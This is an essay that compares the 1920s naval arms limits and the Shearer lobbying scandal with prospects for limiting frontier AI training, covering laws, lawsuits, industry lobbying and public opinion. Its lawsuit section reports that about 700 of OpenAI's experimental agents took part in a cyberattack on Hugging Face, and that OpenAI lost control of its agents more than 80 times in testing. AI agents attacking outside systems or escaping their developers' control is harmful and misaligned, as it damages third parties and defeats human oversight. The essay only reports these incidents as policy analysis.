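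Congress has not regulated frontier AI, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but that the White House might not welcome it. Trump could veto any bill they passed.

The European law comes closest to regulating training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its strongest power is to keep a model off the European market, so it could not stop a training run in Texas. The law also does not cover purely military AI.

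China's 2023 AI rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public, so on paper they do not restrict internal training. But the government has other ways to control companies. In 2021 it barred firms that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit, and most of that industry collapsed within months. It could probably stop its AI developers just as abruptly. Chinese officials can read an American statute, but American officials would have trouble confirming that Beijing had issued such an order or had not quietly lifted it.

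### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for an American law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

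A power to block training would be the nearest American equivalent to cancelling a battleship. The waiting period is much milder. METR estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so even a 90-day wait is shorter than one doubling.

Anthropic has taken some smaller steps without a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and to improve the methods that make it behave as intended. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Other companies may not follow because a delay that long would set them back, and Anthropic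 can drop both measures at any time.

The proposed law would give the United States some of the tools for a mutual limit, but Amodei rejects a general pause, the AI equivalent of a naval building holiday, as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

### The lawsuits against developers

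Two cases filed in San Francisco in November 2026 test whether older laws can restrain AI developers. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing, so a win for the state would extend these laws to a company's internal testing.

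OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack.

The fines California is seeking from OpenAI may be small. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000, but the court could count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum. The state also wants the surrender of profits and court orders to change OpenAI's practices, both of which would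 matter more than the fines.

The case also gives some evidence that legal pressure can bring out facts that companies do not disclose voluntarily. By the state's account, OpenAI acknowledged those 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Shipyards did not have this problem, because they knew when they were building a battleship.

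Four nonprofit groups had already filed a broader suit on 12 November. They asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). A win would impose something like a building holiday on the five American companies. It would be one-sided, because a California judge has no power over Moonshot or Alibaba. A higher court could also overturn it. Both cases are at an early stage.

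### Who controls a private developer

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how few people may decide what a developer does. Fortune describes the company's voting structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

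The investors who bought shares in November therefore cannot force Anthropic to keep racing. Its leaders could accept a limit they thought wise even if the share price fell. They could also refuse one, and a government, which has no vote in the company, would then have to use the law. The arrangement doesn't bind Anthropic to caution either, since the company can amend the trust's powers.

### Private companies and secret state programs

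Governments have long controlled dangerous work that private companies do, and they do not need to own a company or buy from it to do so. An American company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned factories. After two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months.

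The Boeing case also shows how a regulator can come to depend on the company it supervises. The regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the airplane's certification. Few officials understand frontier models as well as the people who build them, so an AI agency could come to depend on developers in the same way. Reactors, chemicals and airliners also change slowly enough for inspectors to learn what to look for.

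A secret state program could be harder to monitor than private companies. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a vast germ-weapons program behind a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Company staff change jobs, investors expect disclosures, and courts can demand documents. Nationalizing AI laboratories would give governments back the power to cancel an order, but it might also let them hide the work behind military secrecy. A rival trying to check compliance would probably be better off with half a dozen large companies, provided the law gives officials real power over them.

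### What a binding commitment would need

Fines alone would not give officials that power. A fine deters a violation only if:

chance of being caught × fine > gain from the violation

If a banned training run is worth $5 billion to a company and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. Today's laws punish lesser offenses. At their rates, a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

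Each country would need at least the following:

- A law that prohibits training above the threshold without a license. If the agency did nothing, the run would be illegal, which would restore the default that helped the naval holiday last.
- Coverage as broad as the 1922 wording, so that the ban applied to training by a country's companies, for them or on its territory, including work by subsidiaries and on rented chips. It would have to cover the government's own laboratories too.
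- An agency that can enter data centers, see what the chips are doing and halt a run at once, without waiting for a court order.
- Penalties that cost more than cheating gains, such as losing chips or the license to train.
- A duty to give the other government notice before changing the law, and some way for it to check that officials are enforcing the law.

The first four are matters of domestic law, and a legislature could pass them before any treaty exists. It could make the law take effect only once the other country had passed its own, so neither would have to stop alone. If the new Congress gave an agency the power to block training, American negotiators could offer China a limit that American companies would have to obey.

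## Industry lobbying and the Shearer affair of 1929

AI companies can lobby against a law that would limit them before it passes. American shipbuilders had a similar interest in opposing limits on warships in the 1920s. Three of them secretly paid a lobbyist, William B. Shearer, to attend the 1927 cruiser talks at Geneva, and he claimed credit when the talks collapsed. If his claim was true, the shipbuilders prevented an agreement among three great powers with a fairly small amount of money.

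### What the shipbuilders paid for

Shearer arrived in Washington in 1924 as a naval expert and the inventor of a one-man torpedo, according to Time's *Lobbyist Shearer*. That year he sued to stop the navy from sinking the unfinished battleship *Washington*, and later admitted that the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst had paid for the suit. He also released what he described as naval secrets, including a war game in which the British fleet destroyed the American one in 80 minutes.

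Shearer's later employers were Bethlehem Shipbuilding, Newport News and American Brown Boveri, which owned New York Shipbuilding. Bethlehem's president, Eugene Grace, described two fees in a letter printed with Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929). Bethlehem and other shipbuilders hired Shearer in December 1926 for $7,500 to promote American merchant shipping, and again the following spring for $25,000 to work at Geneva. Grace wrote that Bethlehem paid a third of each fee and dropped Shearer after learning in December 1927 what kind of man he was. The two fees total $32,500, but Shearer said he had received $51,230, so the other companies probably kept paying him.

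Shearer and the companies later disagreed about his instructions. New York Shipbuilding's president, Clinton Bardo, said the companies had sent Shearer "as an observer only," because they needed to know where naval building was heading and could not learn this from the newspapers. Shearer said they had hired him to write articles, make speeches, and interview officials and reporters. Both accounts were self-serving, but the companies' is harder to believe because Shearer was already well known for demanding a bigger navy. Time quotes Senator William Borah asking whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave."

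### Six weeks at Geneva

At the conference Shearer gave reporters a daily handout with tables comparing the fleets. Wythe Williams of the New York Times recalled that few correspondents felt able to ignore it, and that British reporters checked the figures and had to admit they were correct. Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, later said the same. Shearer got on well with most of the American delegation, though not with Gibson or Admiral Hilary Jones. He concealed who employed him, writing to the secretary of a church peace group, "I do not represent any company of any kind."

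Shearer accompanied his accurate tables with a hostile account of British aims. The press cable *Against Britain* reports that William Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation, complained about this in a letter to The Times of London in October 1929. Bridgeman had said at Geneva that Britain would not dispute the American claim to parity, and he accused Shearer's side of deliberately misrepresenting this position. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929), the journalist Drew Pearson told senators that Shearer was often with the naval experts and had seemed a real influence against goodwill between the two countries.

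In the summer of 1929 Shearer sued the three companies for another $257,655, which turned an old rumor into a scandal. President Herbert Hoover was then trying to reach a naval agreement with Britain. On 6 September he defended every American's right to campaign openly for a larger navy, but condemned contractors who "secretly attempt to influence public opinion" and asked the attorney general what the government could do about it.

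A Senate subcommittee then held hearings from 20 September 1929 to 11 January 1930, which the Senate Naval Affairs Committee published as *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). Bethlehem's chairman, Charles Schwab, told the senators that hiring Shearer had been "most unwise." Frederick Palen, a vice president of Newport News, acknowledged his part in the hiring and resigned.

### Whether Shearer caused the failure

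Shearer's claims changed with his audience. Time's *Arson* reports that he claimed to have spent sums "well up in six figures" to break up the conference, which would be at least twice what he said the companies had paid him. He was suing for a larger fee, so he had good reason to exaggerate his achievements. According to the cable *Naval Propagandist*, he told the senators that he did not claim to have broken up the talks and that he favored parity with Britain.

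The cruiser dispute was real and began years before his contract. According to *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, the immediate cause of the failure was that the Americans could not win concessions from Britain on cruisers.

The dispute also outlasted Shearer's exposure. During the scandal, The Spectator (1929) reported that the naval problem was essentially the same as in 1927, because American experts still objected to the total cruiser tonnage that the Admiralty wanted. The governments settled the dispute in London in 1930.

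Shearer may still have made a compromise at Geneva somewhat harder by encouraging American newspapers to distrust the British. But Pearson and Williams described his effect on the press and on goodwill, which does not show that a delegate changed position because of him.

Shearer has a better claim to have influenced Congress. He lobbied for a bill to build fifteen more cruisers, which became law in early 1929. According to the cable *American Shipbuilders*, he wrote to the president of Newport News in March that a secret British document he had obtained had affected the bill's course in the Senate. In a complaint printed with Hoover's *Telegram Denying Association of Admiral Hilary Jones With William B. Shearer* (1929), Representative J. V. McClintic of the House naval committee said that Shearer had often brought him arguments for more ships without revealing who paid him. However, the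 failure at Geneva was itself a strong argument for building cruisers, so Congress might have passed the bill without Shearer.

### What the Nye Committee added

A Senate committee under Gerald Nye reopened the case in 1935 as part of a wider investigation of the arms industry. The Senate Munitions Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) found that the three companies had $53,744,000 of naval work at stake at Geneva, all of it awarded by the navy a few months earlier. Shearer's fee for the conference was about 0.05 percent of that amount. The companies later reported profits of 25 to 37 percent on four of the cruisers ordered in 1927, for a total of $10.7 million.

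Shearer testified that Admiral William Pratt had urged him to go to Geneva and that he himself had received secret navy information. If this was true, he had backers in the navy as well as among the shipbuilders. The senators also found signs that the navy used shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. But Pratt probably did not oppose naval limits in general, since he later advised the American delegation in London and supported the 1930 treaty.

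The committee recorded Shearer's boasts, including one that eight cruisers were under construction because of him, but it did not find that he had caused the conference to fail. Four of its seven members wanted to nationalize the munitions industry and the other three wanted stricter supervision, according to *Munition Makers*, a press cable.

### Why the shipbuilders did not stop the treaties

In 1922 the shipbuilders stood to lose much more than in 1927, since Hughes was offering to scrap fifteen new capital ships. They had little time to organize, because he kept the list of ships secret until he read it out. They also had to persuade many legislators in a reluctant Congress to vote more money for the ships, while the treaty's supporters only needed Congress not to fund them.

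By 1930 the scandal had made it awkward to oppose naval cuts openly. The Spectator's *Naval Reduction* (1929) predicted that Hoover's denunciation would give the movement for cuts great momentum. The hearings ended ten days before the London conference opened.

The London treaty also left the shipyards plenty of work. The United States had eight 10,000-ton cruisers under way, and the 1929 law provided for fifteen more. The treaty allowed it 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, enough for 18 of those 23 ships. The shipbuilders therefore lost the prospect of five large ships but could still build light cruisers. Shearer's lobbying may even have helped the negotiators, since Churchill had expected the Americans to build slowly and the new law gave Britain more reason to settle.

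### AI companies in Washington and in the 2026 elections

AI companies now spend far more on politics, and they have to disclose much of it. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report). Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, but OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

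Election spending is much larger. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

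Two rival networks spent this money:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

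(Anthropic gave its own money to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that nobody use it for elections.)

Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's campaign against him fits the wider purpose described in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) of blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

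After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such expenditure, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. White (2026) finds in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that in races where the money could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

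### The dispute over regulatory capture

Some AI companies lobby for rules. In September 2026 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the detailed plan Amodei published in November "regulatory capture." The term means that companies bend regulation to their advantage, often by obtaining rules that weaker competitors cannot afford to follow.

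Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, shares the suspicion behind the term "regulatory capture" but thinks the term is wrong, because big companies don't need to capture these regulations when they created them.

Amodei's plan gives some support to both sides. Audits and outside testing would burden a small developer more than a large one, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors. But a compulsory wait after building a much stronger model would mainly delay the leading developer, which is often Anthropic. Amodei would also let states go beyond most federal rules, whereas a company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably prefer a single national standard.

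A self-interested proposal can still set a useful limit. Hughes's offer in 1921 served American interests, but it also required the United States to give up ships. An AI company could similarly support a version of the law that placed a heavier burden on it than on its rivals.

The split in the industry is also narrower than the election spending suggests. Amodei rejects a general pause, and the safeguards that Public First wants are far weaker than a halt to frontier training. If governments proposed a halt, the two camps might well oppose it together.

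### How AI lobbying differs from the shipbuilders'

Shearer's $51,230 would be worth about $1 million today, so the AI super PACs spent roughly 80 times as much on one set of elections. The $180 million in donations is still small compared with the business at stake, at about one four-thousandth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest this year. The comparison is rough because these companies are not the main donors, but the industry could afford to spend much more if it faced a halt.

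A bigger difference is what each industry needs from the government. Shipbuilders needed government orders. In 1931 a lobbyist for one yard described his competitors arriving in Washington "with their tongues hanging out and all teeth showing" after Congress passed a naval spending bill. AI companies have customers and investors, so they only need Congress to do nothing. A bill can fail in a committee, in either chamber or on the president's desk, and a lobby that wants to stop it has to succeed at only one of these stages.

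Governments also depended on shipbuilders' knowledge. The Nye Committee found that private companies were drawing most of the plans for several types of warship. Naval officers could still judge a cruiser for themselves, but officials setting a limit on AI may need developers to tell them what a training run can produce. A developer could influence the limit with accurate but selective figures, much as Shearer influenced reporters with his tables.

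### Evidence that lobbying was blocking a limit

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit its own frontier training, so lobbyists have had no such offer to block. To show that they had blocked one, a researcher would first need evidence that the governments wanted it, such as an agreement between the two countries' negotiators on a training threshold, or a statement by a majority in Congress that it would vote for one.

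The researcher would then have to connect the defeat to the companies. Useful evidence would include legislators who changed sides after donations or threats when others from similar districts did not, or amendments copied from a company's draft. Private records would be better evidence if they showed that developers' opposition led officials to drop a limit they thought wise. For Geneva, the records of British ministers suggest that their position came from their own views about trade routes and American intentions.

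Election results are weaker evidence, because a super PAC can deter legislation without winning races. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide not to introduce a similar bill. Comparing the number of AI bills in state legislatures before and after that primary would help test this, especially in states where the networks were active.

Disclosure will be of limited help, because federal lobbying reports name the bills a company worked on, but companies don't have to state which side they took. If Congress in 2027 considers a power to block training runs, the reports will identify who lobbied on it, but finding out what they asked for may again take a lawsuit or a subpoena.

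## War weariness, disarmament movements and public pressure on AI

Supporters of the American battleship program in 1921 faced voters who were tired of war and taxes. Women's groups, churches and labor leaders campaigned for disarmament, and the Senate voted for naval talks before the president had called any. Many people now worry about AI, but they want different things done about it, and no disaster has yet united them.

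### Borah's resolution

On 14 December 1920, Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed that the United States ask Britain and Japan to join it in halving naval construction over five years. Borah had helped keep the country out of the League of Nations, and according to The National Interest, he wanted to disprove President Wilson's argument that the United States would have to arm heavily if it stayed outside the League.

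Wilson's navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, was meanwhile asking a House committee for a bigger fleet. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920), he called even a five-year check on building a "blunder worse than a crime." The student newspaper sided with Borah because his resolution answered Japan's objection to disarming while the United States remained free to build.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version of Borah's proposal in January 1921, according to the Evening Post's *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). In May the full Senate voted 74 to 0 to add the proposal to the navy's funding bill. The House then approved it by 330 to 4, according to the Auckland Star's *Armaments Limitation* (1921).

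Congress was ready to give up less than these votes suggest, since a legislator could vote for talks and for naval funding in the same bill. Before the House voted, President Harding had also written to its Republican leader, asking the House to express support, in any form, for limiting arms. The Senate voted before Harding sent that letter, so its vote is better evidence of pressure on him.

### The campaigns of 1921

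The Women's Committee for World Disarmament formed in March 1921 to use voters' political power to press the president and Congress. That month it held mass meetings in fifteen states, according to a press cable headed *Disarmament*. Borah told the Washington meeting that five powers had spent more than $16 billion on their armed forces in 1920. William Jennings Bryan, a three-time presidential candidate, sent a telegram supporting disarmament by agreement if possible and "by example if necessary."

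In November the National Council of Women, in its *Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session* (1921), thanked Harding in the name of "ten million organized women" for calling the conference. The council was a federation, so it probably counted women in several clubs more than once. A month later the social reformer Jane Addams led 500 women with torches and banners to the building where the conference committees met, as The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921) describes.

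Nance (1971), in *The political role of religious pacifism during the inter-war years*, reports that supporters of the conference sent more than 13 million messages, or about one for every eight Americans, though one person could send several. The groups behind the campaign included the League of Women Voters and the Federal Council of Churches.

The government welcomed much of this pressure. Harding put four women and Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, on the official committee that advised the American delegates. The General Committee on the Limitation of Armament promised in its *Declaration and Membership* to focus public opinion "in fullest harmony with the call of the President." So some of the autumn campaigning supported a decision Harding had already made.

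The campaigners had both moral and economic reasons. In *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament* (1921), Borah warned that Germany might come to dominate Europe's economy because the victors had relieved it of the cost of an army and navy. The journalist Ida Tarbell heard people all around her say that the conference would end war. In *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (1922), she worried that it might instead become "a kind of glorified international committee on tax reduction," because its agenda put armaments ahead of the disputes that caused them.

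### Opinion in Japan and Britain

Ozaki Yukio, a veteran member of Japan's parliament, wanted his government to seek a naval agreement with Britain and the United States. His party expelled him in early February 1921, officially because he had not supported its bill to widen the right to vote. The Waikato Times' *Japanese Politics* (1921) reports a belief that the real reason was his stand on disarmament. Twenty-seven members resigned in sympathy.

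Days later the Diet rejected a disarmament resolution by 245 votes to 33, according to a cable from Tokyo (*Disarmament*, 1921), though other accounts give different numbers. Speakers against the resolution said they favored disarmament in principle but Japan could not go first. That position left room for an American invitation, since Japan would then not have to go first.

Ozaki kept campaigning and gained some support from business. Press' *Disarmament* (1921) reports that in June a committee of the Osaka Chamber of Commerce resolved to petition the government to propose a conference itself. Fanning credits Ozaki with persuading more politicians to call for talks, and gives this as one reason Prime Minister Hara changed his mind about attending. Hara also feared that Britain and the United States would meet without Japan.

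In Britain the loudest demands came from newspaper owners who wanted lower taxes. The brothers Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere usually supported naval spending, but Northcliffe now complained of "probably useless battleships" and Rothermere of government "squandermania." Lloyd George even offered to make Rothermere civilian head of the navy, but Rothermere refused. The British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) appealed to Britain's representative at the conference. It quoted Harding's invitation, in which he called the huge cost of arms rivalry a burden on prosperity and a danger to peace.

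Fanning thinks peace groups had the most influence in the United States, where they could lobby many independent-minded legislators. Strong parties controlled policy in Britain, and peace groups in Japan faced censorship and a weak parliament.

### How Hughes used the public

Bryan led the cheering from the gallery for Harding's welcoming speech. Hughes then read out his list of ships in front of members of Congress and reporters from around the world. Because Hughes made the offer in public, a government that refused would have to explain why it wanted to keep building. If he had made it in private, the other governments' naval staffs could have raised objections before the public heard of it.

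In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian Thomas Buckley writes that Hughes made it difficult, though not impossible, for Britain and Japan to reject his proposals entirely. Ernest May says in the foreword that the plan's instant popularity left the admirals at the conference powerless.

American naval officers still had no chance to testify against the treaty when it came up for ratification, because neither the Senate Foreign Relations Committee nor the House naval committee held hearings. The Senate debated it for a few days, and only one senator voted against it. Buckley calls the debate shallow and thinks the government then oversold the treaty by announcing that it had ended naval competition.

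### How much public opinion mattered

The National Interest says that Congress "forced Harding's hand." John Maurer, in the collection he edited with Goldstein, agrees with Dingman that the United States shaped its proposal "primarily for domestic political reasons." Fanning, by contrast, ranks pressure groups below the memory of the war and the wish to save money. Buckley thinks the American public cared more about taxes than about preventing war.

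These historians disagree less than they seem to. Fanning doubts the influence of organized campaigns, but a public that remembered the war and wanted lower taxes could put pressure on politicians without joining a peace society. Nobody took opinion polls in 1921, so historians cannot measure how much of that mood the campaigns created.

Nance suggests that the messages may have worked because the final treaty was close to Hughes's original proposals, which peace groups had supported. But Hughes kept those proposals secret until he announced them, so the groups could not have campaigned for them beforehand. The New York Council for Limitation of Armament, a coalition that included the Federal Council of Churches, also wanted to abolish submarines, eliminate poison gas completely and remove all foreign forces from China, but it achieved none of these aims.

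The best evidence that public opinion influenced the treaty is that Hughes proposed much deeper cuts than the admirals expected. The US Navy's senior advisory board wanted to finish the 1916 ships, and Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, assumed that any agreement would let the Americans do so. Maurer thinks a treaty allowing a managed build-up had been a much more likely outcome than the cuts Hughes proposed. Harding's need to satisfy Congress explains the proposal more easily than strategy does. Public opinion had much less to do with the terms, since Japan accepted 60 percent of American strength in return for the freeze on Pacific bases.

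### The window after 1918

Buckley calls 1921 a "propitious time in history" because a great war had just ended, people in many countries wanted fewer weapons, and Japan's government was willing to try cooperation. Such a window opens when three things are true at once:

- **A recent catastrophe.** Voters remember what a failure to agree can cost.
- **No imminent enemy.** Governments can give up weapons without expecting to need them soon. Germany had lost its fleet, and although American and Japanese officers planned for war with each other, neither country was about to attack.
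- **Unfinished programs.** Most of the American capital ships authorized in 1916 were still under construction. No fleet yet depended on them, and scrapping them saved the rest of their cost.

Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, hinted to the Americans in 1921 that time was short. The alliance between Britain and Japan was due for renewal, and Lee thought disarmament would be harder if the two countries signed a new one.

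All three conditions weakened in the 1930s. Fanning writes that by 1936 memories of the war had faded as a new generation grew up. Crises in Manchuria, Ethiopia, the Rhineland and Spain made disarmament look unwise. Politicians in Britain and Roosevelt's America had also come to value shipyards for their jobs. The World Disarmament Conference in Geneva adjourned in June 1934 and never met again.

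Pacifism outlasted the window. Women's organizations brought 180,000 signatures from Japan to the London conference of 1930. Nance describes a survey of American clergymen, published in 1931, in which more than half of the 19,000 who replied said they rejected war absolutely and would refuse to fight. Those who replied were probably more pacifist than those who did not, but over 10,000 of them still gave this answer.

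By then this feeling affected the democracies much more than Japan. Fanning argues that public opinion and tight budgets kept the United States and Britain from outbuilding Japan once they sensed it was breaking the limits. In Tokyo, officers who opposed the treaties had become the stronger faction, and some had turned to assassination. Public pressure had helped bring about an agreement when all three governments felt some of it, but it could not make Japan keep to one.

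### What people fear about AI

Polls can now measure public moods that politicians had to guess at in 1921. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was 50 percent in the United States and Italy but 16 percent in South Korea.

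Pew did not include China, but a 2024 Ipsos survey found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population, but the gap is too large to dismiss. If it persists, an American president might face strong public pressure to limit AI while Chinese leaders face little. The Chinese public also has fewer ways to influence policy than the Japanese public had in 1921, when Ozaki could at least force a vote in parliament.

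Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents changed anyone's mind. "Concerned" also covers very different worries. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and people can easily agree to it when the question mentions no drawbacks.

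The clearest votes on AI so far have been about data centers. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, in 10 states by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centers in nearly every case, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B.

These voters may still help those who fear a catastrophe, just as people who wanted lower taxes helped the peace movement in 1921. But a taxpayer and a pacifist could both get what they wanted if the government stopped building battleships. With AI, different worries lead to different remedies:

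| Worry | Likely remedy | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Make data centers pay for new power plants and lines | Raises its cost somewhat |
| Land, water and air pollution | Local bans or stricter conditions | Delays it or moves it elsewhere |
| Jobs | Support for workers, or limits on replacing them | Small, unless it cuts developers' revenue |
| Catastrophe | A limit on training | Stops or slows it |

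A company could satisfy many of the November voters by building its own power plant in a remote county. If enough places refused data centers, computing power would grow more slowly, but only in the United States. That would give China no reason to stop.

### Campaigns for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Over 100,000 people signed the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Americans sent about a hundred times as many messages about the Washington conference, when the country had a third of its current population. Activist groups such as PauseAI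 hold demonstrations, but most have been small.

The more unusual pressure comes from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The naval equivalent would have been engineers at Bethlehem Shipbuilding petitioning for a way to slow battleship construction. In 1921 most of the experts opposed the public's demands, and Hughes had to overrule them. AI employees could help officials judge whether a limit would work, and legislators may take their warnings more seriously because their pay depends on the technology.

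The employees asked for less than Borah, who wanted a specific cut within five years. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if they chose to. This may be the more useful request for now, since many of the monitoring tools are not ready, but it does not commit anyone to a limit.

### Whether it takes a disaster

Tarbell wrote in 1922 that the world's great peace efforts "have been born of wars fought rather than of wars that might be fought." Nance quotes a contemporary estimate that put the First World War's toll at almost 13 million lives and $338 billion. AI has had no comparable disaster, though OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 a "warning shot."

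The employees' letter appeared the same month. Over the next four months, Amodei called for a slower pace, the United States and China announced their incident channel, AI companies signed the White House accord, and California sued OpenAI. Other events and pressures may have contributed to these steps. None of the steps limits the size of a training run.

The closest precedent may be the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which frightened both superpowers without leading to war. Within a year they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and banned nuclear tests above ground, but they kept building missiles. The incident channel resembles the hotline. A near miss can evidently persuade rivals to reduce the risk of accidents, but it may not persuade them to give up something they value.

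The break-in may still lead to a limit. Borah introduced his resolution 25 months after the Armistice, and the powers signed the naval treaty 39 months after it. But governments may have less time with AI, because at the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow more than a thousandfold in 39 months.

Governments have reached other agreements without a disaster to prompt them, such as the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in orbit. They gave up little by accepting those bans but would give up much more by halting frontier AI training, so they would probably need a stronger reason to agree to a halt.

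A disaster might also make the race worse. The First World War gave Americans a reason to build the 1916 fleet, and only later a reason to scrap it. The change was partly in how people explained the danger. Battleships had caused only a tiny share of the war's deaths, since fewer than 9,000 sailors died at Jutland, its one great clash of battle fleets. But many people blamed the naval race between Britain and Germany for helping to cause the war, and they did not want another such race. If an AI system caused a disaster that Americans blamed on China, they would probably demand better AI of their own. They would be more likely to support a joint limit if they concluded that any developer, in either country, could have lost control in the same way.

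AI only partly meets the other two conditions for a window. The United States and China are rivals but not at war, much like the United States and Japan in 1921. Canceling the many unfinished data centers would save money, but they will soon be finished. Each year of delay leaves less computing power that governments could give up before anyone depends on it.

A resolution like Borah's could test whether public concern about AI has reached politicians. Members of Congress could add a request to a bill they already wanted to pass, asking the president to invite China to negotiate a limit on AI training. They would risk little by voting for it, as in 1921, so a large majority would not prove that they would accept the limit itself. But if they would not even ask for talks after a serious incident, public worry about AI would still be far from producing a treaty.
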